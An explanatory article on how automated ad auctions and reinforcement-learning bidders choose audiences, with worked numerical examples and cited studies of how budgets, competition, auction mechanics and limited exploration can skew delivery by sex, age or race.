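# Hidden discrimination by reinforcement-learning systems that target and bid for online ads, and how to detect it

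## How does an automated system decide who is shown an ad?

Online platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Google Search sell their ad space largely through automated auctions. Each time a person opens an app or page with room for an ad, software compares the competing ads and picks one within a fraction of a second. Each showing of an ad is called an impression. A large campaign buys millions of impressions, too many for people to price individually, so advertisers rely on automated bidding software, which decides how much to offer for each impression based on the advertiser's budget and goal.

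The systems that choose who sees an ad learn from records of who clicked, bought or signed up. Some use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. Such a system can learn to favour or avoid people of one sex, race or age, or to seek out people who are easy to exploit, without being told to. The people affected can't easily notice, because they don't see the ads shown to other people.

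### From the advertiser's form to the eligible audience

Suppose a college in Chicago wants to advertise an evening bookkeeping course on Instagram, which Meta owns. The college starts by filling in a form to set up an ad set, which Meta defines as a group of ads with the same budget, schedule, bid settings and targeting. Targeting is the advertiser's choice of who may see the ad. The college chooses Chicago residents aged 25 to 54. Its eligible audience is everyone who fits that description and could see the ad.

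The audience an advertiser allows might include a million people, but a budget of $50 a day will pay to show the ad to only a small fraction of them. The platform chooses which of them see the ad, and this choice is called delivery.

An ad can reach a demographically skewed audience even when the advertiser targets everyone equally. Meta bars advertisers from targeting certain ads by gender, age or zip code, but it conceded in *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) that people's interests and activity could still affect how ads spread across demographic groups. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also describes bias that arises during delivery when the advertiser's settings neither favour nor exclude anyone.

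The advertiser also chooses an optimization goal, the result that the platform should pursue. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, the platform uses this goal to decide which people get the ad. If the goal is app installs, for example, the ad goes to people who are more likely to install the app. In one of Meta's examples, $10 pays for about 1,000 daily unique views of an ad for an app, and in another it pays for a single install. Switching the goal from views to installs tells the platform to prefer some members of the eligible audience over others, even though the advertiser's targeting stays the same.

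### One auction, with numbers

The college chooses clicks as its goal. A woman who fits the targeting now opens Instagram, and there is room on her screen for one ad. Meta's system runs an auction among the ads that could appear there, and the ad with the highest total value wins. Imana and colleagues give the formula, which matches the three components in Meta's own account:

**Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality**

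The bid is the amount the advertiser offers for the result it wants, in this case a click. The estimated action rate is a machine-learning prediction of how likely this person is to produce that result. Meta says it bases the prediction on signals such as clicking an ad, engaging with a Page or installing an app. Ad quality is a score for the ad, including its image and text. Multiplying the bid by the action rate gives the expected worth of one impression to the advertiser. The quality score is added to that product, so it has to be on the same scale.

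Let the bookkeeping course compete with an ad for running shoes. All the numbers here are invented.

| Ad | Bid per click | Estimated chance of a click | Bid × chance | Ad quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping course | $2.00 | 3% | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.070 |
| Running shoes | $5.00 | 1% | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.062 |

The course wins, although the shoe shop bid two and a half times as much. The prediction made up the difference.

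A second person who also fits the college's targeting opens the app. All the numbers are the same, except that the system predicts a 2% chance that he will click on the course ad. The course ad's total value falls to 0.050, so he sees the shoe ad instead. With these bids, the course ad wins only if the predicted chance of a click is above 2.6%, so a person at 2.7% sees it and a person at 2.5% does not. Because only one ad can win each auction, a small difference in a prediction can determine whether someone sees an ad.

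The formula simplifies a larger process. Platforms have far more ads than they can score in full for every impression, so an earlier stage, called retrieval, selects a smaller set of candidates. Ads that aren't selected never reach the auction. Retrieval is also changing fast. In its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Meta announced a Generative Recommender that uses large language models to reason about ads and a person's preferences together and predict the best ad for that person. The older approach scored every possible ad separately. Meta has put the first such model into retrieval.

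### Pacing

If the college's ad entered every auction with its full bid, its $50 budget might be gone by mid-morning. Platforms prevent this with pacing, which spreads a budget over time. Under the standard setting described in Meta's *Pacing and Scheduling*, the system enters the ad into every relevant auction and adjusts its bid over the day to keep spending steady. It does this with a pacing multiplier, a number that scales the ad's value in the auction up or down.

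In the first auction, if the campaign for the course had been spending its budget too quickly, the system might have multiplied its bid by 0.8. The product of bid and chance would then drop from 0.060 to 0.048, the total value would be 0.058, and the shoes would win with 0.062. The woman who would have seen the course ad at nine o'clock would see the shoe ad at noon instead, even though neither she nor the course ad had changed.

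Pacing allows spending to vary from day to day. In Meta's example, an ad set spends $75 on a day with plenty of results available, $25 the next day, when opportunities are scarcer, and $50 the day after. An advertiser can also turn pacing off, which Meta suggests for flash sales and live events. The ad then enters all eligible auctions at its full maximum bid, and the budget may run out before the end of the day. This would be a poor choice for a bookkeeping course, and it would also change the audience, because people who open the app only after work would have less chance of seeing the ad, or none.

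The multiplier also lets the platform alter who wins an impression without changing the targeting, the ad or the prediction. Meta later used it this way in a system meant to correct unequal audiences.

### Who controls what

Imana and colleagues state that Meta's machine learning controls every term in the formula, including the advertiser's bid, and that the advertiser cannot see the values. This is usually true, because most advertisers set a budget and the platform then bids for them on each user, without reporting the individual bids or what each user cost.

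Advertisers do have some control over the bid, according to Meta's developer documentation. They can set a maximum bid or a cost cap, which limits the average cost per result. Within those limits, Meta still calculates an effective bid from the advertiser's strategy, the amount entered and the probability of getting the result. Only an advertiser who sets a maximum bid and switches off pacing comes close to choosing the bid that enters the auction, and even then the platform supplies the other two terms.

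| Quantity | Who sets it | Can the advertiser see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Advertiser, or Meta in automated campaigns | Yes, for the advertiser's own settings |
| Budget, schedule and goal | Advertiser | Yes |
| Maximum bid or cost cap | Advertiser, if it wants one | Yes |
| Effective bid for each impression | Meta, within any cap | No |
| Estimated action rate | Meta | No |
| Ad quality score | Meta | No |

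The advertiser thus has mostly indirect influence over who sees the ad. It decides what counts as success and how much to spend, and the platform works out which people are worth paying to reach.

### Words for an unequal audience

A protected group consists of people who share a trait, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination. Women looking for work are an example. Computer scientists usually call the trait a protected or sensitive attribute. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) uses this terminology when it describes how automated systems turn a list of personal characteristics into a prediction and the prediction into a decision.

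A vulnerable group consists of people who are easier to harm or exploit than most, whether or not the law protects them as a group. Problem gamblers are the obvious example in advertising, because a casino's most profitable customers may be the people it harms most. Vulnerable groups only partly overlap with legally protected groups. A wealthy, healthy woman belongs to a protected group but may be no easier to exploit than anyone else.

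A proxy is a permitted input, or a combination of inputs, that reveals membership of a protected or vulnerable group. For example, a person's surname and zip code carry information about their race. Meta does not ask its users for their race, so it estimates the racial make-up of an ad's audience with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which turns a surname and a zip code into probabilities for each racial group. Meta applies this statistical method to groups of viewers to measure fairness, and does not give the results for individuals to the system that adjusts the ads.

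Skew is the difference between a group's share of an ad's audience and its share of a stated baseline. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and receive 60% of the ad's impressions, the ad is skewed ten percentage points towards women.

The size of the skew depends on the stated baseline. Women might use the app more than men, and so have more chances to see any ad. If women in the eligible audience receive 58% of all impressions from all advertisers, then against that baseline the same ad has a skew of only two points. Imana and colleagues explain that a 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Department of Justice uses this second kind of baseline. Both numbers are correct, but readers need to know which baseline was used to interpret a figure for skew.

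An ad's audience can also look different depending on whether one counts impressions or reach, which is the number of different people who saw the ad. If 500 women see an ad once each and 125 men see it four times each, women receive half of the 1,000 impressions but make up 80% of the people reached.

Skew is a measurement and does not by itself amount to unlawful discrimination. The law works with two main ideas:

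- **Intentional discrimination**, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, as when an employer sets the targeting of a job ad to exclude women. The nearest European category, direct discrimination, also turns on the reason for the treatment but does not require proof of a hostile motive.
- **A neutral practice with unequal effects** can be unlawful even if nobody intended the inequality, under the name of disparate impact in the US and indirect discrimination in Europe. The party responsible can generally defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate need and that the need justifies the effect.

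An automated system that nobody told to discriminate fits better under the second idea, but a system that in effect identifies women and bids less to show them ads doesn't fit neatly under either.

### How much advertising now works this way

Every ad on Meta's platforms passes through the company's delivery system, which has recently taken over more of the choices advertisers used to make. Meta sells its more automated campaigns under the name Advantage+. According to Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), advertisers running sales, app or lead campaigns now start with end-to-end automation turned on, and the system chooses criteria such as who sees the ads and where. This makes targeting and delivery harder to separate, because the platform controls both.

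Meta put the annual run-rate of revenue through its end-to-end automated tools, which scales up a recent period to a full year, at $60 billion in October 2025 and over $75 billion in July 2026. Meta's total advertising revenue was $59.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $238 billion at a yearly pace, so the fully automated campaigns account for a little under a third of the total. Their share was about 30% in the third quarter of 2025. Because the share has risen only slightly, most of the growth in automated revenue has come from the growth of Meta's advertising as a whole.

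The one-third figure understates automation's role because it leaves out campaigns in which the advertiser picks the audience by hand but lets Meta set the bids. It also doesn't measure the use of AI to make ads. More than 9 million small businesses use at least one of Meta's AI tools to make ad images, video or text.

Advertisers have a reason to accept this automation. On the July 2026 call, Meta described Underneat, an Indian clothing brand that had been setting up each campaign manually and then moved its audience, placement and budget choices to Advantage+. Purchases were 13% higher than they would otherwise have been. Meta chose the example, and one advertiser's success is weak evidence about the average advertiser, but a small firm that hears of such a result has little reason to ask who made the extra purchases.

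Google's counterpart is Performance Max. The advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, text, images and, optionally, hints about its likely customers. Google's software then sets the bids and places the ads across Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other sites. As with Meta's system, the advertiser gives up most of its control over who sees the ads.

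## How does a reinforcement-learning bidder learn, and where is one used?

Bidding software has to estimate what an impression is worth to the advertiser and decide whether to buy it now or save the money for later. Researchers turned to reinforcement learning (RL) for the second decision because each purchase reduces the campaign's remaining budget and so changes its later choices.

### Bidding as a chain of decisions

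In a campaign with $50 to spend in a day, the state is the information the software has when it acts: the budget left, the time left, recent prices and the predicted response to the ad. The action is to raise or lower bids. The reward is the result the advertiser wants, such as clicks, purchases or revenue. The budget is a constraint because a campaign that has spent its $50 can't win any more auctions that day. The software learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, from many such days. Training favours the policy that collects the most reward over the whole day.

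A model that only predicts clicks, like the one behind Meta's estimated action rate, doesn't account for the price or the remaining budget, and it doesn't buy ads. An RL bidder normally uses the prediction from such a model as one of its inputs.

A contextual bandit is closer to RL. It observes a situation, picks an action and learns from the reward, but it assumes that the action doesn't affect the next situation. That assumption is harmless when a website chooses between two headlines, but it fails in bidding, where each purchase leaves less money for later ones. Higher bids bring more clicks in the next 15 minutes, so a bandit that learns from those clicks alone will keep bidding high and spend the day's budget by midday.

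### The best bid for a fixed budget

Suppose an advertiser could see the whole day in advance, with the predicted click rate *v* of every impression and the price *c* that would win it. The advertiser wants the most clicks that its budget *B* can buy:

**maximise Σ xᵢvᵢ, subject to Σ xᵢcᵢ ≤ B**

Here xᵢ is 1 if the ad wins impression *i* and 0 if it doesn't. Because each impression costs very little compared with the budget, the advertiser can come close to the best answer by ranking the impressions by clicks per dollar, *v/c*, and buying from the top of the list until the money runs out. Let λ (lambda) be the clicks per dollar at which the buying stops. The advertiser wants every impression with *v/c* above λ, which means every impression priced below *v*/λ.

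In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The price *c* is therefore the highest bid from anyone else, and the advertiser can win exactly the impressions it wants, without knowing any prices in advance, by following one rule:

**bid = predicted click rate ÷ λ**

At a click rate of 2%, a bidder that demands 2.5 clicks per dollar bids 0.02 ÷ 2.5 = $0.008 per impression, or $8 per thousand. If it demands 2 clicks per dollar, the bid rises to $10 per thousand. The invented example below applies λ = 2.5 to five blocks of a thousand impressions each.

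| Block | Click rate | Price per thousand | Clicks per dollar | Bid at λ = 2.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | $6 | 5.0 | $12 | Won |
| B | 1% | $3 | 3.3 | $4 | Won |
| C | 2% | $7 | 2.9 | $8 | Won |
| D | 2% | $9 | 2.2 | $8 | Lost |
| E | 4% | $18 | 2.2 | $16 | Lost |

The campaign gets 60 clicks for $16. Block E has the highest click rate, but $16 would buy only 889 of its impressions, or about 36 clicks. With λ at 2, the campaign would outbid its rivals for all five blocks, which would cost $43. With only $16, it would run out of money partway through and win only the blocks that came first.

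The rule fits the auction formula already described. A campaign offers 1/λ per click, so the bookkeeping course's $2 bid corresponds to a λ of 0.5. Raising λ lowers the bid, as lowering Meta's pacing multiplier does. An advertiser that also caps its average cost per click needs a second number like λ, but the bidding works on the same principle.

Nobody knows the right λ in advance, because rivals change their bids and traffic surges on holidays. A campaign can start with the λ that would have been best yesterday, but a person or a program then has to correct it.

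### From choosing bids to moving λ

Cai, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *Real-Time Bidding by Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, treated every auction as a separate step. The state was the number of auctions left, the unspent budget and a description of the impression, including its time, location and the user's cookie ID. The action was a price, and the reward for winning was the predicted click rate. They worked backwards from the last auction to calculate how many future clicks each amount of leftover money would bring. The software then bid the highest price at which the predicted clicks from winning at least equaled the future clicks lost by having less to spend. Those lost clicks per dollar serve the same purpose as λ, and they change as the budget and the day run down.

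The researchers tested their method by replaying logged auctions from two Chinese ad companies, iPinYou and YOYI. Each campaign's budget was an eighth of what all the impressions would have cost at past prices. The method won 16.7% more clicks on the iPinYou data and 7.4% more on the YOYI data than bidding in fixed proportion to the click rate. The 16.7% is an unweighted average over nine campaigns, so the smallest counts as much as the largest. At half that budget, the unweighted average gain was 16%, but total clicks rose only 8.6%, from 1,415 to 1,536.

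The method also needed a table with an entry for every combination of auctions left and money left. Cai and colleagues used neural networks to extend the method to 100,000 auctions, which they equate with ten minutes of a medium-sized campaign.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Budget Constrained Bidding by Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, kept the bidding rule and used RL only to adjust λ. Every 15 minutes their software raised or lowered λ by 8%, 3% or 1%, or left it alone. It chose based on seven figures about the campaign, such as the time, the remaining budget, the recent price of impressions and the share of auctions won. None of these describes the person who would see the ad. At any given moment λ is the same for everyone, so if the campaign bids more for one person than for another, the difference comes from their predicted click rates.

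In an example of this learning, again with invented numbers, a campaign has $38 left at 10:00 and λ is 2.5. The software lowers λ by 3%, to 2.425, which raises its bid for an impression with a 2% chance of a click from $8 to about $8.25 per thousand. In the next 15 minutes it wins 100 such impressions for $0.70, with two expected clicks. A neural network estimates that the remaining $37.30 will bring 96 more clicks by midnight, so lowering λ in that state seems to bring 2 + 96 = 98 clicks. If the network's earlier estimate for that choice was 95, training moves it towards 98. The estimates improve over many days of practice, and in each state the software picks the change in λ with the highest estimate.

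Wu and colleagues found that this went wrong in practice. Early in training the estimates of later clicks are poor, so the immediate clicks dominate, and lowering λ always brings more of those. The software learned to spend its budget early in the day, so it rarely got data on how many clicks the money would have bought in the evening. They solved this by giving each action credit for the best whole-day total from any day on which the software had taken that action in that state. The bidder achieved 89% of the best result possible in hindsight with the new reward, compared with about 42% with the original.

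In their main comparison, on logs of 2 billion impressions from a Chinese e-commerce platform, the new RL bidder averaged 92% of the best possible result. A fixed λ reached 53%, Cai and colleagues' method 79%, and a simple rule that compared the share of time left with the share of budget left 81%. Most of the advantage came from campaigns that started with a bad λ. When the starting λ was less than 20% too low, Cai and colleagues' method did slightly better than the new bidder. RL seems to have been most useful for recovering from a bad starting λ, which matters much more in a volatile market than in a calm one.

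### Learning from old logs

A reinforcement-learning (RL) bidder learns by trying different bids, and the bad ones waste advertisers' money. Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023) write in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* that even a slightly worse policy can cost a company of Meta's size millions of dollars within hours. Most later work therefore uses offline RL, which learns from records of past bidding and places no live bids until training is over.

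Offline RL learns from logs that contain only the kinds of bids the old software made. For very different bids, the network's value estimates are guesses, and some will be far too high. A method that always chooses the bid with the highest estimate will tend to choose bids whose value it has overestimated. The usual remedy is to lower the estimated value of bids that are rare in the logs, which keeps the new policy close to the old one.

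At Meta, Korenkevych and colleagues first added small random changes to the bids on a fraction of live traffic. This reduced performance by about 0.5%, close to the most they considered acceptable for two weeks of data collection. They recorded about 200,000 week-long campaigns, with one decision a minute and 1.2 billion decisions in all. They then used RL to adjust about two dozen constants in Meta's existing bidding formula, with a neural network estimating the long-term value of each bid. After training, they discarded the neural network and deployed the formula with its new constants. The deployed bidder did no further learning, and engineers could inspect the formula that controlled advertisers' spending.

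As in the λ designs, the formula produced one number per campaign per minute, and the auction system multiplied that number by each person's predicted conversion rate.

### Bidders that generate a plan for the day

In the worked example above, 96 of the 98 clicks were an estimate. When each estimate depends on the next, errors can build up over the 96 quarter-hours of a day. Guo, Huo and colleagues (2024) gave this in *AIGB* as one reason to move away from RL. Another was that RL bidders are usually designed on the assumption that the present state contains everything relevant, but in Alibaba's logs a longer history helped to predict what came next.

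Their alternative, DiffBid, uses diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. During training, the software adds noise to records of past campaign days, and a network learns to remove it, given how much value each day brought. To bid, the network starts from noise and generates a plausible course for the rest of the day, with the target for total value set as high as possible. A second model then calculates the change in bidding parameters needed to reach the next point on that course.

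In simulation, DiffBid beat the best competing method by between 0.7% and 8%. These scores average the best five of 50 runs for each method, so they are weak evidence of how a typical run performs. But when Guo and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points, DiffBid failed less often than two offline-RL methods.

DiffBid is not strictly RL, because it imitates the good days in its logs and gets no feedback on its own plans. Mou, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search*, point out that such a model may produce an unreliable plan when asked for a better day than any in its logs. They add RL by training one network on the logs to score plans, then training the planner to produce higher-scoring plans, within limits that keep it near the logged data, where the scores are trustworthy.

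Work from 2026 has gone further in this direction:

- Dou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGB-R1*, divide the job in two. Large language models are too slow and too imprecise with numbers to set bids, so one writes a strategy before the bidding period starts and a smaller model turns it into bidding parameters. RL trains both in a simulator.
- Yao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration*, deal with new advertisers, whose only records come from cautious bidding. A generative bidder that retrained on its own plans soon stopped improving. When they also steered it towards unusual plans, it overtook a model trained on the full dataset within three rounds, on a benchmark called AuctionNet.
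- *AHBid* (2026) combines a generative planner, which sets goals across several advertising channels, with a control algorithm that adjusts bids in real time. In a live test in August 2025 its return was 13.57% higher than that of an earlier two-level bidder.
- *SEGB* (2026) describes a test at the Chinese retailer JD.com, whose existing bidder imitated logged behaviour. JD.com gave 20% of its ad budget and traffic to a generative bidder that RL had refined offline.

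The first two are results from simulators and public datasets, so they are evidence of what researchers can build but not of what any ad company runs.

### Where RL is known to run

The most recent documented deployment is at Pinterest, described in *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026). An ordinary feedback controller does the bidding, comparing a campaign's results with a target every few seconds and correcting the bid. RL determines how strongly the controller reacts. Once a day, it picks one of nine combinations of controller settings for each campaign, all close to the standard settings. Pinterest did not want a neural network to set bids directly, because such networks can fail badly and engineers may struggle to find out why.

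Whether this counts as RL depends on the definition. Zhou and colleagues set the weight on future rewards to zero, so the software learns only from the same day's results, and they acknowledge that this makes it a contextual bandit. To account for the longer term, the engineers designed a separate weight that shifts the emphasis from cheap clicks to spending the budget as a campaign nears its end. After the launch, they compared the new system for two months with a small group of campaigns on the old settings. Clicks cost 0.7% to 1% less under the new system, but the comparison group was too small for a proper statistical test.

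*UniVA* (2026) describes a different use of RL. In Tencent's system for WeChat Channels, part of the WeChat app, RL trains the model that chooses which ad to show. RL therefore affects which ad each viewer sees much more directly than in a system that adjusts one λ for an entire campaign.

Live tests at five named companies gave these results:

| Company | Source | What the new software did | Test | Result |
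|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vlion | Cai and colleagues | RL set each bid | 5 campaigns over 4 days, July 2016 | 44.7% better click performance than the fixed rule |
| Meta | Korenkevych and colleagues | Used constants that offline RL had tuned | Two one-week tests, about 50 billion impressions each | Main performance measure up 0.17% and 0.16% |
| Alibaba | Guo and colleagues | Generated a plan for the day | 2,068 campaigns, February 2024 | Sales value up 2.81% compared with an offline-RL bidder |
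| Tencent | *UniVA* | RL trained the choice of ad | 20% of traffic, March 2026 | Sales value up 0.22% in the first version and 1.03% in the third |
| Pinterest | Zhou and colleagues | RL chose controller settings daily | One week | Cost per click down 0.25%, revenue unchanged |

These percentages measure different things against different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The 44.7% comes from a very small test against a fixed rule. Meta and Pinterest started with bidders that already worked well and gained a fraction of a percent, which is still worthwhile at their scale. The Alibaba test also shows that an offline-RL bidder was handling real campaigns there in 2024, although it did worse than the method it was compared with.

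A launch is stronger evidence of regular use than a live test, so the firmest cases are Meta and Pinterest, which both measured their systems after launching them. In both systems, RL adjusts a conventional bidder and never sets a bid itself. Wu and colleagues, who worked at Alibaba, state that their λ-moving framework was already in use in industrial ad systems, but their published comparisons all come from logged auctions. Zhou and colleagues write that budget pacing at LinkedIn, Yahoo and Alibaba still relies mainly on ordinary controllers. Both accounts can be true of Alibaba, since a company of that size may well run several bidders at once.

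Some evidence that RL bidders are in use can't be matched to a specific product. *HOBA* (2026) reports a December 2025 test of RL bidding agents on 4,982 campaigns at "a major advertising platform". An advertiser can't tell from that description whether its own campaigns were included.

More often, the product is well known but the method behind it is unclear. Wu and colleagues list Google and Facebook alongside Alibaba as platforms that offer automated bidding within a budget, but every method in this section can provide that service, including a fixed λ. Google's Performance Max sets bids automatically, but that is not evidence that it uses RL. The same is true of Meta's Advantage+, even though Meta has used RL to tune a bidding formula and, separately, to correct skewed audiences.

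## How can it come to treat groups differently when nobody asked it to?

A bidder that divides each predicted click rate by λ can show a job ad mostly to men without using any data on sex or race. The five main causes are the price of reaching a group, the all-or-nothing result of an auction, too little exploration, feedback from past delivery, and a reward that differs from the benefit to the viewer. Several can act on the same campaign.

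### Some people cost more to reach

Suppose, using invented numbers, that competition from other advertisers sets the price of a thousand impressions at $7.50 for men and $9.50 for women, and that both groups click 2% of the time. With λ at 2.5 clicks per dollar, the software bids $8 per thousand for everybody and wins only the impressions shown to men. With λ at 2, it bids $10 and wins both. A tight budget calls for a high λ, so cutting the budget can turn a mixed audience into an all-male one. This is the correct result when measured in clicks per dollar, because a dollar buys 2.7 clicks from men and only 2.1 from women.

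The best-known evidence for this cause comes from Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?* They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and ran the same Facebook ad for it in 191 countries. The ad showed a picture and the words "Information about STEM careers", and targeted men and women over 18. The website offered at most $0.20 per click. In 29 countries where the ad had not reached 5,000 people after a week, the website raised this limit, to $0.60 at most. Once more than 5,000 people in a country had seen the ad, the website paused it there at the end of that day.

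| Age | Impressions, men | Impressions, women | Click rate, men | Click rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| 65+ | 192,317 | 153,470 | 0.16% | 0.21% |

Men received 28% more impressions than women overall, and 45% more among people aged 35 to 44. Women clicked more often in every age group, so an algorithm that had learned only who clicks on this ad should have favoured women.

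Lambrecht and Tucker also checked whether the gap followed local attitudes, using World Bank figures on women's employment, schooling and legal equality. None of these had a significant relationship with the gap in the number of people reached, and neither did a country's wealth. (With impressions as the measure, two of the figures did, but they pointed in opposite directions.)

Price is a better explanation. Facebook's suggested bids averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women, with a clear premium between the ages of 25 and 44. The website still paid almost the same per click for both sexes, about 12 cents, because it had one maximum bid for everyone. It lost the expensive auctions, so they never entered the average. And because women clicked more often, an equal price per click meant that showing the ad to a woman cost roughly a quarter more than showing it to a man.

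Women may cost more to reach because retailers bid more to show them ads. Data from a separate online retailer showed that women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men who did so to put something in their shopping cart, so a shop selling toothbrush holders may have good reason to outbid a careers website for ads shown to women.

The size of the skew in this study depends on the baseline. Lambrecht and Tucker report that women make up 59% of Facebook's active users worldwide but only 44% of its profiles. Women received 44% of this ad's impressions, which is 15 points below their share of active users but equal to their share of profiles. Neither baseline is quite right, because the 5,000-viewer rule gave small countries far more weight than they have in the worldwide figures. Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on price suggestive because they could not see the auctions.

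They repeated the campaign in the US on three other platforms, spending between about $100 and $181 on the two for which they report the total:

- On Google's display network, women received 26,817 impressions and men 38,000, although women clicked far more often (1.71% against 0.97%).
- On Instagram, women received 1,560 and men 9,595. Here men clicked more, and a click from a woman cost $1.74 against $0.95, so price and predicted clicks may both have contributed.
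- On Twitter, women received 52,363 and men 66,243. The impressions shown to women were cheaper, at about $0.59 per thousand against $0.71, so this result gives the price explanation little support.

*Discrimination through optimization* (2019) describes a cleaner test, which ran the same Facebook ad at daily budgets from $1 to $50 and changed nothing else. The share of men in the audience fell as the budget rose. The correlation was −0.88 when the ad targeted all US adults and −0.73 when it targeted lists of random phone numbers. The λ example predicts this pattern if it costs more to show ads to women.

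An advertiser might try to solve the problem by giving men and women separate budgets. Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, but Facebook rejected the ads because its rules forbid employment ads that target only one sex.

### Fair advertisers can produce an unfair result

Competition can skew an ad's audience even when women's market price is no higher than men's. *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (2019) gives an example with two advertisers, each with $30 to spend at $1 per impression. One wants only women and the other wants anybody. Men and women visit the page in turn, and a coin toss settles ties. After 20 men and 20 women have visited, the neutral advertiser has spent its budget on all 20 men and about 10 of the women, so its audience is two-thirds male.

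Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that each advertiser can meet its own fairness standard while the system that chooses between them breaks one of those standards. The standard they use, individual fairness, requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a task have similar chances of each outcome. For a job ad, the relevant similarity might be qualifications, and for a grocery ad it might be interest in grocery delivery.

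Take two equally qualified people, Ana and Ben, again with invented numbers. A job ad bids for each of them 80% of the time. A grocery ad bids for Ana 70% of the time and for Ben 20%, which is fair because Ana is much more interested in grocery delivery. If both ads bid, the grocery ad wins. The chance of seeing the job ad is then:

**(1 − chance that the grocery ad bids) × chance that the job ad bids**

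This comes to 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% for Ana and 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% for Ben. Dwork and Ilvento showed that for any two tasks with non-trivial standards of similarity, and any rule for choosing the winner, some pair of individually fair advertisers will produce an unfair combination. They expect the problem to be common in practice, although the theorem doesn't imply that every such pair will cause it.

They also propose a remedy in which the platform first picks one of the ads at random, with the same odds for everyone, and only then checks whether its advertiser wants to reach this person. If the platform picks each ad half the time, Ana and Ben both see the job ad 40% of the time. But the space sometimes stays empty and the highest bidder often loses, so a company that earns its money from auctions is unlikely to welcome the change.

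*Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2019) describes how competition from sellers of children's products can push job ads away from parents. An employer would struggle to correct this alone because it might need to know who is a parent, and Dwork and Ilvento point out that the law may forbid it to collect that information. If it checked its results only by race and sex, it could find nothing wrong even though parents were seeing fewer of its ads.

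### Auctions magnify small differences

Now suppose impressions cost $9.50 per thousand for everyone and λ is 2. The software predicts a click rate of 2.0% for people under 40 and 1.8% for people over 40, so it bids $10 for the younger group and $9 for the older one. All the impressions go to the younger group.

Real prices vary from one auction to the next, which reduces the effect. If they were spread evenly between $5 and $15, the $10 bid would win 50% of auctions and the $9 bid 40%. The system would then win auctions for the younger group 25% more often because of an 11% difference in predicted clicks. The more often prices fall between the two bids, the closer the system comes to winning every auction for the younger group and none for the other.

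In *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality*, Chawla and Jagadeesan (2020) looked for this effect in Yahoo's records of search-ad auctions. They compared users who had received similar bids from largely the same advertisers. When the highest bid always won, even users with almost identical bids could be shown very different ads.

Their alternative gives each ad a probability of winning. It starts every ad at a probability of one, then lowers the probabilities, mostly for the low bidders, until they add up to one. One setting limits the gap between the two age groups in the example to at most 19 percentage points instead of 100, and guarantees at least three-quarters of the total value that the highest-bid rule would achieve. On the Yahoo data, the method preserved over 90% of the value across a wide range of settings. However, it takes the bids as given,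 so if the software underestimates how often older people click, the error passes into the result.

Delivery can also be skewed even when the underlying predictions are accurate. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a study of a live campaign for small-business owners, points out that when groups respond at different rates, skewed delivery brings better results for the advertiser. Equal delivery would then bring fewer clicks. Better prediction therefore won't remove this kind of skew, and may increase it.

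### Too little exploration

A bidder must win the auction to find out whether a person would click on the ad. This is a problem for a greedy learner, which always takes the option that looks best so far and never tries another just to gather information.

Suppose a bidder starts with 100 impressions in each of two groups, and the true click rate is 2% in both. The chance that a given group produces no clicks is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. A greedy learner that relied on this count would estimate a click rate of zero, bid nothing, and never win another impression in that group, so it would never get the data to correct its mistake. A single click can also be too few, because it gives an estimate of 1% and a bid of only $5 at λ = 2, which is too low to win at $7.50 or $9.50. The chance of getting at most one click is 40%.

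Overestimates of a group's click rate don't last the way underestimates do. If five people happen to click, the bidder offers $25 and buys plenty of impressions, and its estimate soon falls towards the true rate of about 2%. Small groups are at more risk of a lasting underestimate, because the software starts with less data on them. At a 2% click rate, the chance of no clicks in 50 impressions is 36%.

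In mathematical theory, this is a bandit problem, in which the learner observes only the reward of the option it chose. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) traces the failure to this partial feedback. A greedy learner would do well, even while learning as it went, if every round revealed the rewards of all the options.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows exactly when a greedy learner can get stuck forever. This requires a "decoy", a false estimate that the results of the learner's own choices will keep confirming. For instance, suppose the true click rates are 2% for men and 3% for women, but the software estimates them at 2% and 0.5%. If showing the ad costs the same for both groups, the software shows it only to men, and 2% of them click, which matches its estimate.

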